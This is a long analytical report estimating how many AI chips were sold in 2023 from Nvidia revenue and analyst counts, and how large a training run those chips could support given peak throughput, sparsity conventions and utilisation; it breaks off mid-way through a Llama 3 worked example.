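# Global AI chip production in 2023 and the largest training run it could support

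## What is being estimated, and the calculation in outline

The quantity estimated here is the size of the largest training run that would have been possible if all the AI chips made in 2023 had been used to train one model. A training run is a single long computation in which thousands of processors adjust a large AI model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the data. Its size depends on how many processors a developer can get, how fast they are, and how long they run. During 2023, the number of processors became the limit that people in the industry complained about most, because Nvidia could not make its H100 chip fast enough to fill its orders.

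The calculation takes five numbers and a minute's multiplication. Deciding how far to believe the numbers takes a good deal longer.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the work of an AI chip

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations it uses. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one step. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts that step as two FLOP because chip makers' data sheets usually do. Some measuring software counts it as one, so mixing the two conventions can cause a factor-of-two error. In this report, 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

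A language model is trained on text split into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the chips carry out a forward pass, in which they multiply and add using the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make a prediction. This takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes roughly twice as many FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The European Commission (2025) gives this rule of thumb in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, which uses training compute as one test of which models carry extra duties. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12, or about 7.5e22 FLOP.

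Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so a chip can do them in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a scenario of future AI progress, gives this as the reason AI chips do the job so much better than ordinary processors (CPUs). AI chips include Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022) and Google's TPUs.

Since these chips differ in speed, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed relative to one H100. For example, a row of sales data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 A100s from early 2022 as 46,554 H100-equivalents, a little under a third of an H100 each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, whereas the calculation here uses 16-bit numbers. The difference hardly matters for the A100, since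 the European Commission's 16-bit figures (about 300 trillion FLOP/s for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100) give nearly the same ratio, but it would matter for a chip that gains less than the H100 does from 8-bit arithmetic.

### Why chips looked like the limit in 2023

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) reported that the H100 would stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024, even though Nvidia was working towards shipping more than 400,000 a quarter. It also reported that a shortage of chips was keeping OpenAI from releasing models that handle images as well as text, or models that take in longer documents. A month later *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read survey of the market, described Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as effectively out of capacity for anyone wanting hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon's as nearly so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's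 chief executive, had said the company would be happier if people used its products less.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The survey added up guesses about individual buyers, such as 50,000 H100s for OpenAI, 22,000 for the start-up Inflection and perhaps 30,000 for each large cloud company, and got about 432,000 chips, worth some $15 billion. According to the survey, this total counts some chips twice, once for the cloud company that buys them and again for the customer that rents them. Patel and colleagues also thought that some buyers were rushing to build products with no proven market. The way Nvidia allocated chips is better evidence of a shortage. Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but according to the survey a buyer's allocation ultimately depended on whom Nvidia preferred to supply, so a developer with the money to buy chips could still go without.

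However, much of the complaint was about running finished models for users, not training new ones. Altman said OpenAI was short of capacity for both, but that if he had to choose, he would take more for serving users. Serving users affects training indirectly, because chips used for it are not available for the next training run. The shortage outlasted the H100. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still describes demand as exceeding supply.

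### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes it on silicon wafers, which are thin discs 300 mm across. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), TSMC lays down a film of material, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeats this over hundreds of steps. Machines then cut the wafer into rectangular dies and test them. An H100 die is large, at 814 square millimetres, and does arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory could supply it with numbers, so it needs faster memory close by. In the advanced packaging step, which TSMC calls CoWoS, a slab of silicon connects the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from the Korean firm SK Hynix. The common server version of the H100 has five working stacks with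 80 gigabytes between them. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, a server usually holds eight H100s, and the servers go into racks in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and networking. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* estimates, based on one conversation, that it takes about six months from the start of production to a saleable chip. Patel and colleagues found that packaging and memory limited output in 2023, while TSMC had spare wafer capacity.

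### The formula

The European Commission gives developers a simple way to work out training compute from hardware: multiply the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Epoch AI's guide has the same formula. Applying it to the whole world's chips takes one more factor, the share of them that goes to a single run:

**training compute = number of chips × share given to one run × peak throughput × utilisation × seconds**

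As a small example of the formula, one model the Commission describes took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Each hour is 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the Commission assumed that the chips achieved half that speed. Multiplying these together gives about 6.5e23 FLOP.

Here, the number of chips means the number of AI chips made and sold in 2023. The share is the fraction of those chips, from zero to one, that work on the same model.

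Peak throughput is the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never sat idle. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and as a rough rule halving the bits doubles the speed. An H100's peak throughput is about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2e15 with 8-bit ones, so two correct figures for its speed can differ by a factor of two.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak throughput that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Chips lose throughput while they wait for data from memory or from other chips across the network, and when the work is not divided evenly among them. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. This repeated arithmetic does not count towards utilisation, and the Commission lets developers leave it out of the total.

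The last factor is the length of the run, taken here as 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A developer could train for longer, but chips and training methods keep improving, and at some point it is better to stop and start a new run with the improved ones. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study of the limits on training, assumed runs of two to nine months.

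### A first pass with round numbers

If one training run used 1 million H100s, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s, their combined peak would be 1e21 FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, they would do 3.5e20 FLOP of useful work per second, or 3.0e27 FLOP over 100 days.

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is usually estimated to have taken 2.1e25 FLOP. The first-pass answer is roughly 140 times as large. The million chips could have done GPT-4's training arithmetic in about 17 hours, a job that would take a single H100 about 1,900 years.

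Two other estimates multiply the same factors. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that one developer would get a quarter of the 2 million H100s that Epoch expected Nvidia to ship that year, enough for a run of 6e27 FLOP. That is twice the first-pass figure from half as many chips, mostly because the study assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and a six-month run. A forum post, *Largest AI model in 2 years from $10B*, started from a budget and reached about 1e27 FLOP, with a 90% range from 3e26 to 5e27. These two estimates and the first-pass figure are within a factor of six of one another, but this is only mildly reassuring because they share a formula and most of their assumptions, and would share any mistake in them.

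### What kind of ceiling this is

The first-pass figure is a supply ceiling, meaning the largest training run possible if a stated share of the chips went to it. Setting the share at 100% gives a generous upper bound, because no single developer was going to get every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that even at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The 2024 study put the share one developer might own at 10–40%. Applying that range to the first-pass figure gives 3e26 to 1.2e27 FLOP, or about 14 to 58 times GPT-4, before the developer sets aside any chips for serving users.

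The ceiling also assumes that the chips have all the power and supporting equipment they need. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 has a peak power demand of 1,700 watts, including its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, so a million of them would draw 1.7 gigawatts. All the AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, spread over many sites and already full of other work. The ceiling can still be used to rule out a claim that someone could have trained a larger model on the year's chips, but not to estimate how large a model anyone was likely to train.

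Annual output also differs from installed stock, which is all the AI chips in working data centres, whatever year they were made. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) put the capacity of all graphics chips and TPUs at about 4e21 FLOP/s in early 2023. That rough estimate, probably at peak speed, starts from the whole market for graphics chips, so it includes more than AI chips. A million H100s would provide about a quarter of that capacity. A developer who could take over old chips as well as new ones could therefore have done a larger training run than the year's output alone would support.

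A chip that left the factory in December 2023 could not do 100 days of work before the new year. "The run that 2023 output could support" therefore means a run on the whole year's chips after they were installed, in 2024 at the earliest. The $10 billion estimate likewise includes an expected delay of about a year before a run could start on all the chips the money would buy.

### Firm numbers and guesses

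Two of the five factors, the share and the length of the run, are assumptions rather than measurements. Readers can substitute other values and rescale the answer.

Peak throughput is the most certain of the remaining inputs. Nvidia publishes it, and rounding 989 trillion FLOP/s up to 1e15 changes the result by about 1%. Utilisation is less certain, because only the people who run a cluster can measure it and they do not always publish the figure. Epoch AI's guide suggests 30% for language models when there is no better estimate, and cites a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that reached 43–52% when trying to maximise utilisation. Replacing 35% with 50% would raise the ceiling by about two-fifths.

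The chip count is the least certain input. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the count from revenue, using prices and the company's earnings commentary. Published figures differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study cites both 650,000 H100s shipped to large technology companies by the end of 2023 and 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre chips of all types shipped during the year. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain because the figure comes from leaks and reconstruction, but this affects only the comparison with GPT-4, not the estimate of the largest possible run.

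The Commission asks developers, who know exactly which chips they used and for how long, to estimate their models' compute to within 30%. Nobody outside the chip companies can count the world's chip output that closely. Because the formula multiplies five numbers together, a chip count that is wrong by a factor of two makes the ceiling wrong by a factor of two, however precise the other four numbers are.

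## Company accounts and analyst counts: how many AI chips were made in 2023

Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells, so counts for 2023 are estimates. They either divide revenue from AI chips by an average price or track shipments through the firms that supply parts, assemble servers or buy the chips. The most detailed count uses revenue and gives about 1.0 million H100s, including the version Nvidia sold in China, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents with A100s and Google's TPUs added. Press reports in the summer of 2023 expected roughly half as many H100s, but Nvidia's later accounts make the lower figure unlikely.

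### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2024 ran from February 2023 to January 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the $38.9 billion that Nvidia reported for "compute" in that year, which mostly means chips and the servers built around them. (The data-centre division as a whole took in $47.5 billion, but the rest was networking equipment.) Going by what Nvidia told investors, Epoch attributes about 80% of compute revenue to the H100. It puts the average price of an H100 in 2023 between $27,000 and $35,000, with a middle value of $30,700. The count is then one division:

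**$38.9 billion × 0.8 ÷ $30,700 ≈ 1.01 million H100s**

At $35,000 a chip, the estimate falls to 890,000, and at $27,000 it rises to 1.15 million. Epoch's model subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then repeats the calculation for each quarter, using a different mix of chips each time.

The mix of AI chips Nvidia sold is fairly well documented. Nvidia told investors that by January 2023 H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue, and by September it described the A100 as near the end of its life. China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 there. These versions of the A100 and H100 complied with US export rules until October 2023, when the US banned them too.

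The price is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in May 2023 that the eight H100s in a server cost about $24,000 each, but Epoch found no other report of anyone paying so little that year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) outside China for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 each over three years in which prices fell. If the 2023 price had also been $25,000, the division above would give 1.24 million chips.

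Correcting other errors would lower the count. Nvidia sold some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue paid for other components. Epoch widened its price range to allow for this. Epoch also leaves out the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip released in 2023, so its model counts any L40 revenue as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast 2023 L40 sales of $2–3 billion. At the middle price, subtracting that revenue would remove 65,000 to 98,000 H100s from the count.

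Huang's total of 4 million Hopper chips is the nearest thing to a direct check on Epoch's model, which gives 4.3 million over the same period. However, 2023 makes up only about a fifth of the total, so the 2023 count could be far off even though the totals are close. The check is also not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch fixed a bug that had inflated prices for 2024 and 2025. The fix pushed the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions to bring the count back down.

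For Google's TPUs, Epoch starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Epoch estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue came from Google, then divides that by an estimated price per chip based on manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. The TPU v5e, for example, costs roughly $950 to $1,400 to make, and Epoch thinks Google pays about $2,700 for it. The split between TPU versions comes largely from conversations with experts, so the TPU numbers are less reliable than the Nvidia ones.

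### The reconstruction by quarter

Epoch AI generated the following estimates on 28 January 2026. The figures are in thousands, and the H100 range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| 2023 | H100 | H100 range | H800 | A100 and A800 | Google TPUs | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 57 | 48–67 | 7 | 88 | 168 | 117 |
| April–June | 151 | 128–179 | 32 | 91 | 186 | 245 |
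| July–September | 260 | 219–307 | 57 | 83 | 260 | 394 |
| October–December | 422 | 356–501 | 20 | 24 | 403 | 534 |
| Year | 889 | | 116 | 286 | 1,016 | 1,289 |

Epoch labels its main row "H100/H200", but the H200 only went on sale in 2024, so the chips in that row for 2023 are all H100s. Including the H800s, the Hopper total is 1.006 million.

Adding up the quarterly percentiles gives a range of 751,000 to 1.05 million H100s for the year, and 1.05 to 1.58 million H100-equivalents for all chips. These ranges are too wide if the errors in different quarters are unrelated, because the errors would partly cancel. But the largest source of error is probably the assumed price, and Epoch uses one price range for the whole of 2023, so a mistake in it would shift every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

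The 889,000 here is lower than the 1.01 million from the single division because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods. Nvidia's fiscal year leaves out January 2023 and includes January 2024. If sales ran evenly within each quarter, switching from the calendar year to the fiscal year removes about 19,000 H100s and adds 184,000, which raises Epoch's count to 1.05 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the kingmaker says analyst firm Omdia* reports that Omdia, a market research firm, put Nvidia's 2023 revenue from data-centre chips at $34 billion. At Epoch's share and middle price, that gives 886,000 H100s.

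Output was rising so fast that shifting the counting period by one month changes the total by about 165,000 chips. Nearly half of the year's H100s came in the last quarter and over three-quarters in the second half. The exact dates therefore matter when comparing a forecast with an outcome, or one firm's "third quarter" with another's. The number of chips sold in 2023 also differs from the number made, since some chips finished in December reached buyers in January. Epoch counts deliveries, and nobody publishes a count of chips made.

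Epoch AI has revised the dataset several times. On 29 January 2026 it announced new assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying when, which raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36%. The table above already includes that change. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, but this affects only the 2024 and 2025 figures. Epoch last updated the sales data on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips* page. Indirect evidence suggests that the 2023 numbers have not changed much. Epoch wrote in the autumn of 2026 that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and the January table shows a 5.9-fold increase, from 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later.

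An older Epoch AI series, which tracks the combined speed of all Nvidia chips sold, stays within about 20% of the newer data from April 2023 to October 2024 if each entry is read as the stock on its listed date. The entry for the fourth quarter of 2023 is dated 1 October and puts Hopper chips at 4.6e20 FLOP/s, or about 465,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. This makes more sense as the stock on that day than as the stock at the end of the quarter, because the January 2024 entry is equivalent to 910,000 H100s, close to the newer data's 928,000 for everything sold up to the end of 2023. If the entries were end-of-quarter stocks, the two series would differ by a factor of two at the end of 2023.

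### What the counts from 2023 were counting

The most widely circulated figure in 2023 came from the Financial Times, which reported in August that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s that year. AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023) presented this as Nvidia's own expectation and noted that it was unclear whether the 550,000 included the chips for China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* instead attributed the figure to several insiders linked to Nvidia and TSMC, and said Nvidia had declined to comment. A second Financial Times report, relayed by Business Insider, gave a target of 500,000 for 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million for 2024.

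These were forecasts, made before most of the year's chips had shipped. The latest data-centre revenue available to Tom's Hardware was $4.28 billion, for the three months to April. Two quarters later, Nvidia reported $14.5 billion. By Epoch's count, Nvidia had sold 207,000 H100s by the end of June, so it needed to sell another 343,000 in the second half to reach 550,000, and it sold about twice that many. If the forecast left out the H800, that would explain only 116,000 chips of the gap between the forecast and the Hopper total.

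The forecast of 550,000 H100s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts if it is taken as the actual outcome. Dividing the $31 billion that Epoch attributes to the H100 by 550,000 gives about $57,000 a chip, while analysts in early 2024 generally put the price at $25,000 to $40,000. The 80% share could be wrong instead, but 550,000 H100s at $30,700 each would bring in only $17 billion. Allowing another $3.5 billion for H800s leaves more than $18 billion of compute revenue. To earn that at around $12,000 a chip, Nvidia would have had to sell about 1.5 million A100s and A800s in a year when it was winding down the A100. Comparing a calendar-year forecast with fiscal-year revenue exaggerates the discrepancy a little, for the reason given above, but shifting the period by one month would not remove it.

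Omdia's count for the third quarter came later in the year and was much higher. Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis, in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, wrote that Nvidia had shipped "nearly half a million H100 and A100 GPUs" in the quarter and would pass half a million in the next. They based this partly on the $14.5 billion of revenue, so it is not purely a shipment count. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* left out the A100s, although the article included them. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* also reported 500,000 H100s and checked the number by multiplying it by prices of $20,000 to $40,000, which gave revenue of $10–20 billion. The actual revenue falls within that range, but the range is too wide to show whether the half-million includes A100s.

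Epoch's table lists 400,000 Nvidia chips of all four types for July to September, but the $14.5 billion is for Nvidia's fiscal third quarter, which ended in October (TrendForce gives November to January as the fiscal fourth). Shifting Epoch's figures a month later raises them to about 422,000, so Omdia's estimate is less than a fifth higher. A difference in average price could explain much of the remaining gap. If compute made up the same share of data-centre revenue as it did over the full year, Omdia's half-million chips brought in about $24,000 each on average, compared with roughly $27,000 in Epoch's model. The two estimates agree well given how little information either firm had.

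Omdia also estimated that Meta and Microsoft each bought as many as 150,000 H100s, and that Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each bought 50,000. Tom's Hardware ran these figures next to the quarterly count, as if they covered the same three months. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) specifies that they are what the companies would have received by the end of the year. The six figures add up to 500,000, nearly all of the Financial Times forecast, which would leave almost nothing for other buyers. As a Chinese company, Tencent would have been buying H800s, so Omdia was probably counting at least some H800s as H100s.

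Even those buyer estimates may be low. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* notes that one indirect customer, most likely Microsoft, accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in its fiscal 2024 annual report. Since data-centre revenue alone was $47.5 billion, that customer spent at least $9 billion. It could have bought about 240,000 H100s if it bought no other chips and split its spending between chips and networking as other customers did. That figure is rough, because Nvidia only estimates what indirect customers spend and this one surely bought some cheaper chips too. Still, for $9 billion to have bought only 150,000 chips, the customer would probably have had to spend much of it on other equipment.

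Counts based on shipment weight or server numbers depend on assumptions about the weight of each unit or the number of chips per server. Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped 900 tons of H100s, or 300,000 units, in the second quarter of 2023, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*. This implies about 3 kilograms each, and any error in the assumed weight would make the count wrong. Epoch estimates 183,000 Hopper chips for April to June, or about 228,000 if Omdia meant Nvidia's fiscal quarter, May to July. DIGITIMES, which tracks server assemblers, expected about 172,000 high-end AI servers to ship in 2023. At eight chips each, that would be 1.4 million chips, close to Epoch's 1.29 million from Nvidia alone. However, DIGITIMES includes Google's TPU servers in its total, and the assumption of eight chips per server fits Nvidia's standard servers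 better than Google's.

Taken at face value, Omdia's figures for the last three quarters of 2023 add up to about 1.3 million Nvidia chips, compared with Epoch's 1.14 million for April to December. The contemporary counts that are half of Epoch's were therefore forecasts for the year made in the summer, while those made after the big quarters are as high as Epoch's or higher.

SemiAnalysis, which published the July 2023 article by Patel and colleagues, forecast more than 3.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. This forecast covers both 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't conflict with the 550,000, and it was very close to Epoch's later count of 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by then. The 3.76 million mentioned earlier is for all the data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023. Dividing fiscal 2024 compute revenue by that number gives only about $10,000 a chip, less than the price of an A100, so a large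 share of those chips must have been smaller, cheaper processors that nobody would choose for a large training run.

### Converting the chips to H100-equivalents

The companies that Epoch tracks for 2023 sold 2.3 million chips. TPUs were 44% of these chips but only 15% of the total in H100-equivalents, because most were Google's TPU v5e, a small chip designed to be cheap, with about a fifth of the H100's peak speed.

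Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* confirms that the weights are based on 8-bit speed without sparsity. Epoch chose this measure because developers now use 8-bit numbers widely, and argues that the choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips. The ratios among the A100, H100, TPU v5e and TPU v5p are the same in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, but the TPU v4 is an exception because it reaches about 275 trillion operations per second in either format. It is therefore worth 0.14 of an H100 at 8-bit and 0.28 at 16-bit.

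For a calculation at 16-bit speed, the TPU v4 should therefore have twice the weight that Epoch gives it. Google bought about 196,000 of them in 2023, which the table counts as 27,000 H100-equivalents and which would count as 54,000 after the correction. The weight of the older TPU v4i should also be doubled, but there were fewer than 10,000 of those. Correcting both would add about 28,000 H100-equivalents, or 2%, to the year's total, raising it from 1.29 to 1.32 million. This is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the price of an H100.

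Epoch counts every H100 at full speed, which overstates their total computing power because Nvidia also sold a slower plug-in version. By the peak figures that Tom's Hardware quotes, the plug-in card has only about three-quarters of the speed of the version in most large servers. If, for example, one in five H100s had been plug-in cards, the total computing power of the H100s would be about 5% lower, which would more than cancel the TPU correction. H800s and A800s count the same as H100s and A100s, because Nvidia met the export rules by slowing the links between chips without reducing their speed at this kind of arithmetic.

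### Makers missing from the 2023 count

Epoch AI's estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so the 1.29 million figure includes none of their chips. Epoch AI does not correct its running totals for this because, it says, these companies accounted for less than 10% of production as of the first quarter of 2024, and probably less before that. Its table supports this for total sales since the start of 2022, of which the three companies made up about 9%. In the first quarter of 2024 alone, however, they accounted for 232,000 of 925,000 H100-equivalents, or 25%.

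That quarter is a poor guide to 2023, though. Trainium2 makes up more than a third of the 232,000, even though Amazon launched it in late 2024, because Epoch spread its estimate for the year evenly over four quarters. Another fifth is AMD's MI300X, which came out in December 2023. Excluding those and two other new products leaves about 89,000 H100-equivalents a quarter from older chips, mainly Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia and Huawei's Ascend 910B. At that rate for all of 2023, the older chips would add 357,000 and bring the world total to about 1.65 million.

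This allowance is generous because sales of AI chips were growing quickly, which makes a rate from early 2024 too high for most of 2023. More than half of the 89,000 also depends on Amazon having deployed a million older chips in 2024, but Epoch's range for that number goes down to 200,000. Adding 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents seems more reasonable, for a total of 1.4 to 1.5 million. A 2023 TrendForce forecast, reported by Evertiq, also suggests that the omission is modest but not trivial. It gave Nvidia 60–70% of that year's AI server market and the cloud companies' own chips over 20%, with Google's the most numerous of these.

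Epoch also leaves out Intel, Meta, Microsoft and the chip start-ups in every year, and thinks that together they account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

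## Chip specifications and measured training runs: how much work one chip does

Large training runs have typically used 35–45% of their chips' peak throughput for useful arithmetic. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at 35% of peak it does about 1.1e22 FLOP in a year. Nvidia's product page shows a peak twice as large, which is easy to copy by mistake.

### The sparsity asterisk

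The H100 page from Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic on the SXM version, the one in most large servers. An asterisk follows the row's name. A data sheet from Nvidia (2024), which rounds the figure to 2,000, explains that it assumes sparsity and that the chip reaches half as much without it. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and the instructions for a training benchmark from Nvidia use 989 as the 16-bit peak. (The product page does print 989, but in the row for a different format, TF32, and with the same asterisk. Anyone who copies it from there gets the right answer by luck.)

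Sparsity means that many of a model's parameters are zero. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing, so a chip can save time by skipping it. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes Nvidia's version of this feature, which needs at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring parameters. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), the chip uses an index of where the other values are to select the numbers they must be multiplied by, and skips the rest. It processes the matrix in half the time, and the advertised speed includes the skipped multiplications.

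Nvidia's 2021 paper offers 2:4 sparsity as a way to speed up finished models. Using it during training is harder, because the parameters change at every step and the software has to choose the zeros again each time (*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, 2026). The backward pass also multiplies by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the groups of four no longer line up with the direction in which the chip reads them. Researchers have found ways around both problems for some models, but were still working on them in 2026. Forcing half the parameters to zero can also make a model much less accurate. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the reasoning accuracy of the language model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%.

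Using 1,979 as the peak in the formula doubles the estimate. A million H100s at 35% utilisation for 100 days would appear to do 6.0e27 FLOP instead of 3.0e27. The error cancels out if utilisation is also measured against 1,979, because a run that everyone else puts at 40% then comes out at 20%, and multiplying the two gives the correct useful speed. The estimate is wrong when the peak and the utilisation use different conventions.

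### The A100 and TPU v4 for comparison

Nvidia's A100 data sheet is clearer because it lists both speeds, 312 trillion operations per second without sparsity and 624 with it. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists 275 for Google's chip. The speeds below are in the same unit, without sparsity.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 16-bit speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
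| A100 | 312 | 624 | 0.32 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 0.28 |

The 8-bit figures for the A100 and TPU v4 are for whole numbers, which developers use mainly for running finished models.

Peak throughput is a poor guide to which of two similar chips will train a model faster. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that Nvidia's A100 has a 13% higher peak than Google's TPU v4. In a standard set of speed tests, however, TPU v4 systems trained the language model BERT 15% faster than A100 systems of about the same size, and the image model ResNet 67% faster. Part of the reason is that Nvidia quotes the A100's peak at its highest clock speed, 1,410 MHz. In Google's measurements, the chip averaged 1,280 MHz while training BERT because Nvidia's software limited its power use. At that clock speed, its peak would be about 283 trillion FLOP/s, close to the TPU's.

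Google was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and both test models are tiny by 2023 standards, so these ratios don't justify changing the weights in the chip count. But the H100 also falls short of its peak in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, cites 794.5 trillion FLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve on matrix multiplication. That is 80% of the official peak, not counting time lost waiting for other chips.

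### Number formats and 8-bit training

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. FP16 and BF16 both take 16 bits but divide them differently. FP16 has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction, which makes it the more precise of the two. However, it cannot represent anything above 65,504, and very small numbers in the backward pass can round to zero. BF16 has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction, which gives it about the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number. Developers of large language models mostly prefer BF16 for that reason, and the A100 and H100 run it as fast as FP16.

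FP8 takes 8 bits, with either 4 for the exponent and 3 for the fraction or 5 and 2. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes less time to fetch from memory or send to another chip. However, shorter formats have larger rounding errors. Training adds up many small adjustments, and any that are too small for the format are lost. Developers therefore mix formats. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta measured the training speed of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the BF16 peak but added up the gradients, which determine how each parameter should change, in 32-bit numbers.

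Nvidia's benchmark suggests that 8-bit training is about 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit, which would raise the first-pass supply ceiling from 3.0e27 FLOP to about 4.8e27. In theory, the ceiling would double. Nvidia ran 50 training steps of the same Llama model in each format, and on 576 H100s a step took 17.5 seconds in BF16 and 11.0 seconds in FP8. Utilisation fell from 55% to 44%, probably because the multiplications sped up more than everything else the chips had to do or wait for. Nvidia's marketing also implies less than the full gain. It projected that H100s with FP8 would train GPT-3 up to four times as fast as A100s, although the H100's peak FP8 speed is 6.3 times the A100's peak.

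A much larger run gained even less from FP8. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training a model called Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 chips, at 390 trillion FLOP/s each. Meta did not name the chip. If it was the H100, that is about 20% of the 8-bit peak, and no faster than Meta had trained Llama 3 in BF16. However, Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such models tend to move more data between chips for each unit of arithmetic, so the number format may not be the cause of the low speed. The 16-bit ceiling is safer for chips made in 2023, and an 8-bit ceiling should be at most about 1.6 times as high.

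### What utilisation measures

Combining the formula for training compute with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the utilisation of a finished run:

**utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput × seconds)**

This is usually called model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) defines it as observed throughput divided by the throughput the same hardware would reach at peak speed with no delays from memory or communication. A chip can be busy all day and still have low MFU, for example because it is repeating work.

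Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling AI hardware, the chips ran at 57.8% of peak counting all their arithmetic, but at 46.2% counting only the arithmetic the model needed. They therefore did about 25% more arithmetic than necessary. Most of the extra was probably recomputation to save memory, since repeating the whole forward pass would add a third to the necessary arithmetic. The 46.2% figure belongs in the formula because it excludes this extra work.

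The 6-FLOP rule leaves out part of the attention step, in which the model compares each token with others in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the missing term as 12 × layers × width × text length for each token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on stretches of 8,192 tokens. The missing term therefore adds 2.0e11 FLOP per token to the rule's 2.43e12, an increase of 8%. Nvidia's count for this model includes a few other small terms and is 9% above the rule. A run with 40% utilisation by the rule would have nearly 44% by Nvidia's count, so the counting method alone can explain differences of a few points between published figures.

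### Llama 3 as a worked example

Meta trained this model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100s. By the rule, the run needed

**6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP**

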